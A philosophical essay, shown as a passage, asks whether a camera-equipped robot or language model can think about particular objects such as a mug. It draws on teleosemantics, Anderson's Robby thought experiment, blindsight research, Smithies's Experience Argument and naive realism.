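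The robot's link between the word "mug" and a vector from its cameras is sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that for referential grounding, the robot must also use information that the vector carries about mugs, and the vector must have the function of carrying that information. The first requirement is easy to meet, but the second depends on whether a machine can have functions that don't come from the people who use it.

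### Whether training can supply a function

Dretske and Papineau both allow that learning, as well as evolution, can give a state a function, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is no agreement about which kinds of selection count. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the training of neural networks qualifies. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the more accurate one, and training then makes such answers more likely. If an internal state survives this process because it carries information about the world, carrying that information becomes its function.

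More tentatively, they argue that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the board. When researchers changed a piece in this record from one player's to the other's, the network predicted moves that fitted the changed board. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots*, Koch proposes that a model can inherit the reference of names from human text, without perception.

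These arguments have a surprising consequence for systems with cameras and bodies:

| System | What it learned to do | Does this ground its states in the world? |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Match pictures with their captions | Doubtful, because success means only finding the right match |
| SayCan | Turn instructions into steps for a robot, with no further training on how the steps turned out | The robot's body adds nothing |
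| RT-2 | Turn images and instructions into actions that achieve physical goals | Plausibly, because success depends on physical results |

The example robot could belong in any of these rows. The case that its states are about mugs is much stronger if its network learned by trying to lift mugs than if it learned only to match pictures of mugs with captions. Attaching an arm to a network trained only on captioned pictures does little to strengthen that case.

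The contrast between captions and ratings is less clear than the argument requires. People who rate answers can only reward what they *believe* to be true, so the function of a model's states might be to track what raters approve of. This is the distance problem again, with the raters as a link between the model and the world. On Neander's ordering of means and ends, the states would have the function of tracking the facts if training used approval as a means to accuracy. But the engineers, not the training process, treated approval as a means, and a function that depends on their purposes looks derived. Learning to lift mugs largely avoids this difficulty, because whether a grasp fails doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it.

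The engineers also chose lifting mugs as the goal, but choosing what a process will select for is different from deciding what the resulting states mean. People who breed sheepdogs choose which dogs have puppies, and nobody concludes that a sheepdog's perception is about sheep only because breeders interpret it that way. A rule written by hand is a weaker candidate, since the engineer's intention is the only explanation of what it is for. Dretske held that a machine could acquire original intentionality by learning but could not have it from the moment it was made.

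If history matters this much, two systems can be identical now and still differ in whether they represent anything. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014) returns to an earlier passage about an exact double of a person, formed when drifting molecules happen to come together. Millikan says the double would have "no ideas, no beliefs, no intentions", because it has the wrong history. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the same result for a language model whose random starting values happen to match those of a trained model. They add that even a little training would begin to give it the functions it lacks.

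Many people find this hard to accept, because the double would talk and act exactly like the original person. The result matters less for real machines. When a factory copies a trained network into a thousand robots, each copy exists because the original did its job well. The copies therefore plausibly inherit the original's functions, as animals inherit theirs, and only a copy that arose by accident would lack them.

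### Robby and the composition problem

Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, argues that causal connections and functions don't determine what a robot's states are about, because they don't determine what is part of the robot.

Anderson imagines a mining robot, Robby, that meets every functional condition for having beliefs and desires but isn't conscious. John supports his family with Robby's earnings from a distant planet, where its specially adapted sensors find C1, a compound used in medicine. When the market for C1 collapses, John moves Robby to a second planet, where by luck its sensors respond to C2, a valuable solvent. Robby now announces four kilograms of C1 less than a metre down only when there are forty pounds of C2 at least fifty feet down.

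John corrects this with two cheap translation modules. One, between Robby's language system and its voice, changes "C1" to "C2" and also changes the weights and depths. The other, behind the microphones, changes "C2" back to "C1". People hear Robby say that it loves mining C2, while its language system produces and receives sentences about C1.

If the modules are part of Robby, John has repaired a faulty connection between Robby's words and the world, and Robby wants C2. If the modules are outside Robby, Robby is deceived and still wants C1. Anderson argues that the causal connections are the same on either description, so they don't determine where Robby ends. The question of what counts as part of Robby is the composition problem, and if it has no answer, neither does the question of what Robby believes and wants.

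Anderson then tells a similar story about a person. A kidnapper takes Sally to an alien planet, where her senses fail in a way that makes her think she is growing flowers when she is really mining C2. The kidnapper puts two translation devices in her brain. It would be outrageous to say that the devices are now part of Sally and that she wants to mine C2. If she discovers the truth after fifty years and says she has been wronged, she is right. Anderson concludes that the devices are external to Sally because of what matters to her, and that what her thoughts are about depends on whatever makes her an object of moral concern.

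On this view, a machine must have moral status, meaning that its interests count, before it can have beliefs of its own. Anderson can think of nothing except consciousness that would give a machine this status, but leaves open that something else might. This brings the view close to the claim that only conscious states have original intentionality.

One reply open to a tracking theorist is that Anderson's target theory fixes a state's content by the information it carries now, whereas Dretske and Millikan also use the state's history. If Robby learned to find C1 through years of digging on the first planet, its states have the function of indicating C1, so they are false when it arrives on the second. Adding the modules doesn't change this. But if John simply built the detectors to find C1, Robby resembles the drinks machine, and we should expect John's purposes to determine what its states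 mean.

Anderson anticipates an appeal to history. Many philosophers think a word gradually comes to refer to whatever now regulates its use, so Robby's "C1" would eventually refer to C2. Anderson objects that any date for the change would be arbitrary. But a gradual change can have clear cases at both ends, as growing up does. If Robby kept learning from its successes and failures on the second planet, its states would be about C1 on the day it landed and about C2 many years later, even with no exact moment of change.

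The modules also affect less than the argument suggests, because they alter the words that Robby speaks and hears but not how its detectors guide its digging. A tracking theorist can therefore work out what the detectors' states represent without deciding whether the modules belong to Robby. The problem remains for Robby's speech, since it is unclear whether Robby sincerely says that it loves mining C2 or a device is distorting its words.

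If the composition problem is serious, it is a problem for people too, because someone with a hearing aid or a brain implant has parts whose boundaries are just as hard to draw. Anderson agrees that causes and functions fail in both cases, but thinks Sally's consciousness settles hers. It is not clear that it does. Imagine a woman who has lived on the alien planet all her life, whose experiences are just like Sally's and whose word "flower" has always gone with C2. She deserves as much moral concern as Sally, but it is much less obvious that she is thinking about the flowers of Earth. Sally differs from her in having grown flowers before the kidnapping, which is the kind of history a tracking theory uses. Moral status explains why it matters to get Sally's thoughts right, but it doesn't seem to determine what they are about.

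Some defenders of tracking theories would also tolerate a little indeterminacy. Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about exact content are misguided if a theory of representation is meant to explain how a system works. Dennett, who denies that even people have original intentionality, would go further and say there is no deeper fact about Robby or Sally. Anyone who finds that unacceptable in Sally's case needs a reason to treat Robby differently.

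Anderson adds that even if tracking theorists are right that Robby really wants C1, frustrating the desires of a robot that feels nothing may matter little or not at all morally. John would still install the modules to keep 25 people from losing their homes. That may be the right decision, but it doesn't rule out that Robby wanted C1 all along.

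## Whether perception must be conscious to supply an object for thought

In Anderson's argument about Robby, what a machine's thoughts are about depends on whatever gives the machine moral status, so consciousness has a very general role. Several philosophers give it a more specific role, holding that a person can think "that mug" only if they consciously experience the mug. People with blindsight seem to offer a test of this claim, because they respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

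### What blindsight patients can do

Blindsight follows damage to the primary visual cortex, the part of the brain that receives most of the signals from the eyes. The damage leaves a person blind in part of the visual field, but a few smaller pathways bypass the damaged area and still carry some information.

Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, DB, in 1974. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* summarises their experiments. They flashed a light in DB's blind field and asked him to look where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but when he reached for it with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance.

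These last tests were forced-choice, meaning that the patient had to pick one answer from a short list. When DB learned his results, he was very surprised and insisted that he had only been guessing. Smithies infers that patients like DB cannot spontaneously use information from the blind field in thought. They can work out from the experimenter's question that something is there and then think of it as "the thing the experimenter is asking about", but this is a descriptive thought.

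Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, points out that blindsight patients cannot freely use the information they get from unconscious perception in reasoning or action. DB's inability to think "that X" could therefore be due to this lack of access instead of his lack of conscious experience of the X.

DB may also have had no information about objects as such. Phillips reports in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that DB's performance fell to chance when Weiskrantz used figures whose lines had matching orientations. For example, DB couldn't tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides. He had probably distinguished X from O by the direction of their lines. Philosophers often remark that a thirsty blindsight patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field, but Phillips replies that such a patient cannot perceive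 shapes well enough to recognise a glass. The robot with two white mugs, by contrast, separates each mug from the table, so DB's inability to think "that glass" is weak evidence about what the robot could think.

Some blindsight patients can direct attention into the blind field. Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (1999) explain how to test for this in *Attention without awareness in blindsight*. People are attending to a place if knowing that something is likely to appear there helps them detect it faster or more accurately. Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (2004) gave a patient called GY a cue to the location of a stimulus in his blind field. The cue helped him judge the stimulus's orientation faster and just as accurately, although he was not aware of the stimulus.

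GY was attending to a *place*, which helped him process whatever appeared there. The experiment did not test the different ability to keep track of one object as it moves among similar ones. The result may therefore be less of a problem than it looks for anyone who thinks that attention makes an object available only by making the perceiver conscious of it.

### Whether blindsight is really unconscious

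Phillips argues that blindsight patients consciously see things in the blind field, but so faintly and strangely that they usually say they don't. The argument relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how willing they are to report it.

On each trial of an experiment, the visual system produces a response of some strength. Random activity produces a response even when nothing is there. Suppose that the responses with and without a stimulus form two bell curves with the same spread, σ, and with averages μ₁ and μ₀. The person's sensitivity is the distance between the curves:

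d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

Someone who has to say whether a stimulus appeared will say "yes" if their internal response is stronger than some threshold, called the criterion. A person with a high criterion will miss many stimuli. But if the experimenter shows the stimulus in one of two intervals and asks which one, the person can choose the interval with the stronger response, so the criterion hardly matters.

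Phillips (2016), in *Consciousness and Criterion*, cites Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey's measurements of GY's criterion. Relative to the midpoint between the two curves, it was 1.87 when GY answered yes or no, and 0.01 when he chose between intervals. On the simplest version of the theory, if d′ were 2, a person with GY's high criterion would say "yes" to only about 19% of stimuli but would choose the correct interval about 92% of the time. The person would seem nearly blind on one test and sighted on the other, even with the same visual signal.

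People can also deny seeing something for reasons unrelated to their experience. Phillips imagines an experimenter who pays a dollar for every correct "yes" and charges a hundred dollars for every wrong one. People would start saying "no" to things they could detect quite well, but few of us would think the money had changed what they experienced.

Patients' reports change with the question they are asked. GY gave far more positive responses when told to press a button if he was "aware" of something than when told to press it if he "saw" something. He has described a moving stimulus as like a black shadow moving on a black background. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested a patient, GR, who reported no awareness when she had to answer yes or no. On a four-point scale, however, she reported vague experiences, and these seemed to account for all her success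 above chance.

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients experience some stimuli, but doubt that these experiences explain the patients' success, because a vague sense that something is there doesn't reveal whether it is horizontal or vertical. Both sides cite *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi, 2016), which tested a patient, SL. Phillips stresses that SL never did better than chance when she reported no experience at all. Michel and Lau reply that she scored at chance on four of the five tasks while reporting awareness more than half the time, so her awareness often had little to do with the features she was judging.

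Michel and Lau also describe an experiment that weakened the stimuli in GY's good field until he did equally well in both. He reported awareness 43% of the time in the good field and 3% in the blind field. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers in both, so he wasn't simply more cautious about the blind field. Phillips answers this kind of result by arguing that people can get the same score by seeing different things. A colour-blind driver can tell from a traffic light's position that it means "stop", while other drivers can tell from its colour. GY's experiences in the blind field may have been so unusual that he didn't count them as seeing.

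A high criterion may be part of what makes vision unconscious. Michel and Lau note that brain cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, and that we don't faintly see an elephant each time. The brain may have its own threshold below which a signal produces no experience, regardless of what the person is willing to report.

The dispute is unresolved, but blindsight isn't a good test of whether demonstrative thought requires consciousness on either side's view. If Phillips is right, the patients aren't perceiving unconsciously, so they can't show what unconscious perception makes possible. If Michel and Lau are right, the patients still lack free use of the information and a proper perception of shape, and either deficit could explain why they don't think "that X".

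### Recognising something before seeing it

The timing of ordinary vision suggests that people can recognise something before they consciously see it. *Having Things in View* (Zięba 2026) cites experiments in which people identified the category of a picture, such as animal or vehicle, within 120 to 150 milliseconds of its appearance. Other studies suggest that people become conscious of a picture no earlier than 180 milliseconds after it appears. If both figures are right, recognition comes first by at least 30 milliseconds. The philosopher Jack Lyons argues that this recognition is a real judgement, because people can act on it deliberately, for example by moving their eyes to a particular photograph.

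The figures come from different studies, and it is hard to establish when an experience begins. Some researchers argue that consciousness must be slow because a later event can change how an earlier one seems. Phillips, in *Postdiction and the speed of consciousness*, denies that such cases show this. Zięba also notes that a claim that people categorise pictures in 13 milliseconds or less relies on the controversial assumption that the brain stops processing one picture as soon as the next appears.

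Even if recognition comes first, it may not involve a singular thought. Someone who has to look towards an animal needs only a state that means "animal on the left", which would fit any animal in that position. Conscious experience could still be necessary for a later thought such as "that dog looks hungry". So the timing evidence supports unconscious classification much better than it supports unconscious thought about a particular thing.

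### The super-blindsighter

Testing whether experience itself matters requires a perceiver who does not experience an object but can use information about it as freely as anyone else. Block imagined such a perceiver, the super-blindsighter. This person starts with ordinary blindsight and learns to guess without waiting for an experimenter to ask. Eventually the answers come to mind, the way some people simply know what time it is. The super-blindsighter says, "Now I know there is a horizontal line in my blind field", but adds that knowing this is quite unlike seeing a line in the good field.

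According to Block, the thought that there is a line is conscious in every sense. The state of the visual system that gives rise to it is access conscious, because it is available for reasoning and action, but it is not phenomenally conscious. Smithies changes the example so that the person forms beliefs straight away, without prompting themselves. This answers the objection that the information reaches the person's beliefs only through a decision to guess.

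No one seems to have found a real super-blindsighter. The best candidate may be a monkey called Helen, who lost nearly all of her visual cortex but could sometimes still move around as if she could see. But Block thinks she may have been seeing with what was left. Even so, the lack of a real case may not show that information can't be freely available without experience. Block draws a comparison with a computer that runs on water, which would stop working if someone drained it, even though an electrical computer could do the same calculations without water. Similarly, experience might be essential to how human brains make information available without being essential to how a machine does it.

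Like the super-blindsighter, the example robot doesn't need to be prompted with a list of answers, because its language module and its planner can look up what is stored under label 17 at any time. This similarity is important, but the two also differ, as a comparison with other perceivers shows.

| Perceiver | Uses the information without prompting | Consciously experiences the object | Is conscious of anything else |
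|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blindsight patient | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Super-blindsighter | Yes | No, by definition | Yes |
| Example robot | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

The super-blindsighter is a conscious person who has often thought "that mug" about things in the good field. Information from the blind field reaches someone who already has concepts, beliefs and an understanding of what seeing is like. The robot may have no conscious life. Its vision is better in one respect, because it follows whole objects over time, while Block's super-blindsighter need only know about lines and letters.

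If the super-blindsighter cannot think "that X", the reason must be that they do not experience the X, and a robot without experience would fail for the same reason. But if the super-blindsighter can, the robot might still be unable to, because thought might require a thinker who is conscious of something.

### The sea of faces

John Campbell thinks that conscious attention tells us which thing we are thinking about, and he supports this view with a story about a crowded dinner. As Smithies reports it, one guest makes a remark about "that woman", but the listener sees only a sea of faces and can't tell which woman the guest means. Campbell then supposes that the listener has some of the abilities of a blindsight patient. The listener can reliably guess what the woman is eating and wearing, and can even point to her, but still experiences only a sea of faces. Campbell thinks the listener clearly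 doesn't know who the guest is talking about.

Sean Kelly disagrees. A person who can locate the woman, follow her around the room and describe her seems to know, in one ordinary sense, which woman she is. Smithies thinks the person may not know this in another sense, but that an intuition about the story can't settle whether that sense is the one that matters for demonstrative thought.

Campbell does offer a theory to support the intuition. On this theory, knowing which thing "that" refers to causes and justifies the ways we check and act on thoughts about it. Campbell argues that conscious attention does this by setting targets for unconscious processes. Suppose someone has to say whether a small x lies inside a closed loop. According to one theory of vision, the visual system spreads a kind of colouring outwards from the x in every direction. If a boundary stops the colouring on all sides,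 the x is inside. The process needs a starting point, and Campbell thinks conscious attention to the x supplies it.

Smithies objects that something unconscious could supply the target just as well. The super-blindsighter acts on particular things and describes them reliably, so some part of their brain must be setting the right targets without any experience of them. An engineer could likewise program the robot to start the colouring process from the region under label 17 and stop at the edge of the mug. If setting a target only means choosing where a process begins, it doesn't require consciousness.

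Campbell has a further reason for thinking that consciousness is needed. A blindsight patient who successfully grasps something knows at most that it is graspable, whereas someone who consciously sees a mug knows *why* they can grasp it, because they are aware of the solid thing that makes grasping possible. Campbell explains this awareness by holding that experience relates us to the object itself. Smithies replies that unconscious mechanisms may also relate us to objects. For instance, Pylyshyn's visual indexes are supposed to connect the visual system directly to objects, and they work without consciousness.

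The dinner story is also a problem for Campbell's own theory. The listener consciously experiences all the faces, including the woman's, and something in the listener's brain sets the right targets, so both of Campbell's requirements seem to be met. But the listener still can't think "that woman". Smithies concludes that the listener lacks a conscious highlighting of one face, and that choosing information for processing is a different kind of attention.

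In *The Role of Experience in Demonstrative Thought*, Michael Barkasi gives experience a more modest role. Barkasi agrees that attention determines what we think about, but only when we direct it voluntarily at one thing. On this view, experience gives us the information we need to direct it. Someone looking at the centre of a pattern of dots can easily shift attention to a nearby dot, but finds it hard to shift it to one at the edge of vision. Barkasi thinks this is because the person experiences the nearby dot clearly, and so knows where to direct their attention.

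But Barkasi argues that information could reach the system that controls attention without going through experience. If so, this role doesn't make experience necessary for thinking "that mug". The robot seems to have such a route, since its planner can search the list of labels and select 17 for closer inspection. A critic could still ask whether this selection is voluntary in the relevant sense.

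Studies of people give some support to both sides. In *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access* (2026), cues affected people's attention even when people couldn't consciously tell which eye had received them. But this effect was automatic, and Barkasi is concerned with attention that people control. *The attention schema theory* proposes that awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. It predicts that attention without awareness is possible but harder to control, just as people find it harder to guide an arm they can't feel. On this theory, the robot would need a good model of what it is attending to, which engineers could build.

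### The Experience Argument

Smithies agrees with Campbell that demonstrative thought requires consciousness, but bases this on what justifies our beliefs. In outline, the Experience Argument is:

1. A person has a demonstrative concept of an object only if they have information about it that gives them immediate, defeasible justification for beliefs about it.
2. Information about an object gives them this justification only if they consciously experience the object.
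3. So a person has a demonstrative concept of an object only if they consciously experience it.

Justification is immediate if it doesn't depend on justification for other beliefs, such as the belief that one's eyes are reliable. It is defeasible if further evidence could overturn it. For example, someone who sees a mug that looks pink may have to reconsider its colour after learning that the lamp gives off red light.

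The first premise comes from Smithies's view that a representation is a concept only if it has a role in reasoning, where we can assess what the thinker does as rational or irrational. The early stages of vision, for example, represent edges and blobs, but we don't need the concept of an edge for this. Evans had said that someone with a demonstrative concept is disposed to form beliefs about the object directly from perceptual information. Smithies adds that this disposition must be rational. We can imagine sharing our concepts with a perfectly rational thinker, but it is much harder to imagine sharing them with someone who is never rational. And it would be irrational to form beliefs directly from information that didn't justify them.

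**The second premise** relies on cases in which reliable information seems not to justify any belief. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a clairvoyant whose beliefs about the President's location are reliably true, although Norman has no reason to think so. Smithies agrees with BonJour that these beliefs are no more rational than guesses. In the blog post *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, Smithies imagines a surgeon who secretly implants a device that detects things behind a patient's head. When the surgeon holds up some fingers there, the patient can guess the number correctly but has no reason to believe the guess.

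Smithies thinks that the super-blindsighter is in the same position. Feeling confident doesn't help, since people can feel confident about a guess. Nor would it help to have reliable beliefs about the unconscious states that produce the super-blindsighter's beliefs. Smithies calls someone who has both sets of beliefs a super-duper-blindsighter, and argues that the second set would be as groundless as the first. By contrast, a conscious experience of a mug seems to confront us with the mug, and so gives us a reason to believe that it is there.

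### Whether reliability is enough

The obvious reply is that beliefs from a reliable source are justified, even if the believer can't tell. Roberto Pereira, commenting on *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, asks why a super-blindsighter whose beliefs are reliable and true wouldn't have knowledge. Eric Thomson suggests that scientists can know that a patient's beliefs are justified because they understand how the information reaches the patient, even if the patient doesn't.

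Smithies answers that real blindsight patients don't form beliefs about the blind field until they learn that their guesses are reliable, and that this caution seems reasonable. If the unconscious information had already justified those beliefs, the patients would have been ignoring good evidence. Smithies also argues that reliabilism could justify someone in thinking "there is an X there, but I have no justification for believing it", which seems absurd.

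The argument about caution is good but limited, because the patients have a special reason to be cautious. They know they are blind in that part of the visual field. Smithies considers a related objection, that the feeling of guessing undermines the patients' justification, and replies that the super-blindsighter has no such feeling. But a super-blindsighter still knows about the brain damage, and the surgeon's patient has no reason to expect information from behind the head. A better test would be a creature that had always formed beliefs this way and had never found them unreliable. It is much less obvious that its beliefs would be no better than guesses. The robot is more like this creature than like Norman, since it has never had any reason to think its cameras don't work.

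The robot could also check its cameras by reaching for what they detect. Smithies would say that any justification it got from these checks would not be immediate, because it would depend on beliefs about reliability. Blindsight patients who learn from their results do depend on such beliefs. But it is not clear that a creature that has a belief about its own reliability must rely on that belief.

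In the same discussion, Jessie Munton raises a different problem. Suppose a super-blindsighter learns that a slight feeling always accompanies accurate beliefs about the blind field. The feeling might then play the same role as experience without any of its richness. Smithies replies that a feeling of confidence can itself be unjustified, so justification can't start there. A visual experience doesn't need justification, and it presents the world as being a certain way. For the same reason, Smithies would not accept a number in the robot's software that records the robot's confidence as a substitute for experience.

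Someone could also accept all this about justification and reject the first premise. The reliable match that Dickie requires between beliefs and their object doesn't obviously depend on an experience that the thinker could cite as a reason. The Experience Argument also works only if "justification" means the same in both premises. The first premise is most plausible if justification requires something fairly undemanding, such as using information in a way that normally leads to the truth, but the second is most plausible if a justified belief must be able to survive the thinker's own critical reflection. On this higher standard, which Smithies defends, the first premise needs more support than the observation that demonstrative thinkers aren't irrational.

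### Zombies and rational machines

Raleigh, in *Comments on Smithies*, makes a related point about zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us but without any experience. Smithies allows that zombies would have states that represent the world, because psychology needs such states to explain behaviour, but denies that they could have justified beliefs. Raleigh replies that we would need the idea of justification just as much, because we couldn't make sense of zombie jurors weighing evidence or zombie scientists drawing better or worse conclusions without calling some of them more rational than others. If we say that zombies have only an imitation of justification, it seems fair to say that they have only an imitation of representation too.

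Raleigh also asks how a belief can be based on an experience that makes no difference to what causes the belief. A zombie would come to say "I am having a white experience" through exactly the same physical steps as its human twin. If zombies are possible, the twin's experience seems to play no part in causing the twin's belief. Smithies claims only that we can conceive of zombies and takes no position on whether they are possible. Chalmers suggests that basing a belief on an experience need not involve causation.

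The point about explanation applies to real machines more readily than the point about causes, although Raleigh doesn't apply it to them. Suppose that a robot's cameras indicate that a mug is empty, its gripper registers the weight of a full one, and the robot relies more on the gripper because the cameras have recently made mistakes. Engineers would naturally call this a sensible use of evidence. Smithies could accept that this description is useful for predicting what the robot will do and still deny that the robot has reasons. But Smithies would then have to explain why usefulness is good evidence of representation and not of justification.

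### Thinking of the mug by description

If the Experience Argument is sound and the robot has no experiences, then the robot can't think "that mug" about the mug on the left. Smithies allows that blindsight patients can still think about things in the blind field by description, and the same might be true of the robot. It could think of the left mug as "the white mug nearest the gripper", for instance, which would be enough to fetch the mug or answer a question about it.

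Unlike label 17, this description would pick out the other mug if someone slid the two past each other. "The mug that label 17 is following" would stay with the right mug, but to use that description the robot would need concepts of its own labels and of following, which it doesn't need to track mugs. A defender of the Experience Argument can say that the tracking isn't thought, just as our own early vision tracks things without forming concepts of them. This reply is less natural if the robot's planner reasons with label 17 directly and never uses a description.

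Descriptive thought may also be less secure for the robot than for a person with blindsight. The patient has ordinary concepts of mugs and places, and plenty of conscious experience to justify beliefs about them. If Smithies is right about zombies, a robot that had never been conscious would have no justified beliefs. And if having a concept means being able to use it rationally, it is unclear how such a robot could have the concept of a mug or of being nearest to something. So the robot can fall back on descriptions only if it can have the concepts they contain, and the Experience Argument does not establish that it can. Smithies's original paper also leaves open how much of our thinking depends on demonstrative thought.

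## Perception as a relation that has the object as a part

Campbell's claim that we need consciousness to think "that mug" depends on a theory of what conscious perception is. Many philosophers believe that light from a mug causes an experience in the perceiver, and that a similar experience could occur with no mug there. Naive realists, also called relationalists, believe that the mug itself is part of the experience. If they are right, seeing a mug makes it directly available for thought, and a robot whose internal states are merely caused by the mug lacks something that people have.

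### The two claims of naive realism

French and Phillips (2023), in *Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science*, imagine someone looking at an ancient oak in a park. According to naive realists, the oak exists and has its features whether or not anyone experiences it, and it is also a "literal part" of the person's experience. They think of the experience as an event, like a car crashing into a wall. The car is part of the crash, which could not have happened without it.

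Locatelli, in *Naïve Realism and the Relationality of Phenomenal Character*, separates two claims that naive realists often run together:

- **The relational claim:** perception is a relation to mind-independent objects and their properties.
- **The constitutive claim:** these objects and properties partly constitute the perception's phenomenal character, which is what it is like to have it.

The relational claim is weak by itself. Nearly everyone agrees that seeing a mug relates the perceiver to the mug, if only because the mug causes the experience, and the robot has a causal relation to the mug too. Masrour and Beck, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the subject, state a stronger version, in which the relation is conscious and primitive, so it is neither the mug's causing the perceiver to be in some state nor the perceiver's representing the mug. On this version,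 the object is also essential to the perception, so a perception of the left mug could not have been a perception of the right one.

The constitutive claim is harder to interpret. Locatelli argues that "constitute" can't simply mean "be a part of". If a house were part of what an experience is like, every part of the house would be too, including a veranda at the back that the viewer can't see. Locatelli instead derives the constitutive claim from the relational one. What it is like to see a mug is the holding of a relation:

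phenomenal character = s R o

Here s is the subject, o is the mug, and R is the relation of having a perceptual point of view on something. A relation can't hold unless the things it relates exist, so the mug is one constituent of what the experience is like. The experience also depends on the subject's eyesight and position.

French and Phillips could accept most of this, because they don't mean that an experience has spatial parts. A car can be a constituent of a crash even if the spare key in its glovebox is not.

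Locatelli also explains how the mug can be both a cause and a constituent of the perception. A clam can cause itself to be attached to a rock, and the clam is also a constituent of its being attached to the rock. This example counters an assumption that would rule out the mug having both roles, since philosophers often assume that a cause and its effect must each be able to exist without the other. So the causal path from the mug to the robot's cameras doesn't show that the robot has *only* a causal relation to the mug.

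### Why a relation and not a representation

French and Phillips say that the way seeing seems to us can motivate naive realism. When we look at a mug, we seem to have the mug itself before us, not a picture or description of it.

Another argument, from the philosopher Charles Travis, concerns the veil of perception. Zięba introduces it with the theory that we see a mug by means of an inner image that resembles it. To check the resemblance, we would have to compare the image with the mug, but on this theory we can reach the mug only through the image. Travis thinks that replacing the image with a representation doesn't help. Suppose an experience represents that there is a white mug ahead, and counts as seeing if a mug fits the representation and caused it in the right way. A perceiver who wants to know whether anything fits can only look again, which produces another representation. If the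 mug is itself part of the experience, nothing stands between it and the perceiver.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Most naive realists accept that someone can hallucinate a mug and be unable to tell that they aren't seeing one. So a perceiver can't independently check whether the naive realist's relation holds either. Naive realists can reply that people who really see a mug don't need to check, but their opponents can say the same about people whose representations are accurate. Naive realism also isn't the only theory that guarantees an object. Masrour and Beck mention the view that seeing a mug consists in having a representation that couldn't exist without that mug.

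Naive realism also seems to conflict with vision science, which commonly describes the brain as working out what is in front of us from incomplete data and representing the result. French and Phillips reply that vision science explains the processing that makes perception possible, whereas naive realism is an account of what perception is. Borrowing an analogy from Campbell, they suggest that seeing might be like looking through a pane of glass that constantly needs adjusting to stay clear. The right adjustment depends on the finest details of the scene. The brain may need to represent the scene to make these adjustments, but we see the scene itself through the glass.

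If French and Phillips's reply is right, people have representations of the mug that help them to perceive the mug itself. French and Phillips don't discuss machines, but it would follow that a robot's vectors and labels are no evidence that it lacks this perceptual relation to the mug. A sceptic would need some other reason to think that the robot's processing fails to do what the brain's does.

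### Two mugs that look the same

Suppose someone looks at the left mug and then at the right one, and can't tell them apart. If each mug is part of what it is like to see it, the two experiences differ in what they are like, even though the person can't notice any difference. Many philosophers find it implausible that experiences could differ in this way if nobody could ever detect the difference by reflecting on them. Masrour and Beck discuss this problem using rubber ducks.

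One way to avoid this result is to say that only general qualities, such as whiteness and roundness, make up what an experience is like. The two experiences are then alike in this respect. But many naive realists want what an experience is like to explain why the person is thinking about the left mug and not the right one, and it can't explain this if it is the same for both mugs.

Masrour and Beck describe another solution, which distinguishes two senses of "phenomenal character". In the narrow sense, it includes only how things appear to the perceiver, which is the same for both mugs. In the broad sense, it also includes the particular mug that appears, and this can help explain how perception lets us think about one mug and not its twin.

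The drawback is that how things appear no longer determines which mug the person sees. That depends on which mug they are related to, which suggests that a relation without any conscious appearance might determine it too.

### Campbell's argument about dispositions

Campbell has a more ambitious argument that perception must be a conscious relation to objects. It starts from a distinction between dispositions and categorical properties. Dispositions are tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances, and Campbell (1994) gives being elastic and being brittle as examples. Categorical properties, such as an object's size, shape and material, affect how it behaves but are not themselves dispositions. A mug is disposed to hold coffee and to break when dropped because it is a hollow piece of pottery.

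Campbell developed the argument in the book *Reference and Consciousness* (2002). It runs roughly as follows:

1. We think of a mug as the thing that grounds its dispositions, and not just as a bundle of dispositions.
2. Experience must explain how we are able to think of it this way.
3. If experience merely represented the mug, it could not explain this.
4. If experience has the mug itself as a constituent, it can, because it puts us in contact with the thing that has the dispositions.

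In a review of Campbell's book *Reference and Consciousness*, Brinck gives two reasons Campbell seems to have for the first two steps. Only perception of an object's categorical properties lets us grasp what the object is like in itself, which we need to do to understand the various ways we can use the concept of it. Campbell also thinks that our understanding of causation depends on grasping categorical properties.

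Campbell's reason for the third step is that representing an object is already a way of thinking about it. Appealing to representation would therefore assume the ability to think about objects, which experience has to explain.

*A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. According to causal theories, to perceive a mug is to have an experience that the mug causes. The paper argues that such theories force us to give up at least one of three attractive claims: that mind-independent objects make our perceptual judgements true or false, that the concepts in these judgements refer to the objects' intrinsic properties, and that experience gives us knowledge of those properties. A relational theory is supposed to let us keep all three.

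By Campbell's argument, the robot might know what a mug does but have no conception of what the mug is like. A robot that learned by lifting mugs could manage with a record such as "the gripper can close here, and this much force will lift it", which describes only what the mug allows the robot to do. The robot may also store the mug's height and shape, but a follower of Campbell could say that it uses these numbers only to predict what will happen when it moves.

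### Two challenges from Smithies

*What Is the Role of Consciousness in Demonstrative Thought?* challenges the claims that representation isn't enough and that the relation must be conscious.

Some representations are non-conceptual, meaning that the perceiver doesn't need to have the matching concepts. A person can see an exact shade of blue without having a concept of that shade. Smithies suggests that experience might represent a mug as a categorical object in this way, and that this could explain how we become able to think of it as one. Representing the mug in experience would then not require the ability to think about it, so the third step of Campbell's argument would fail.

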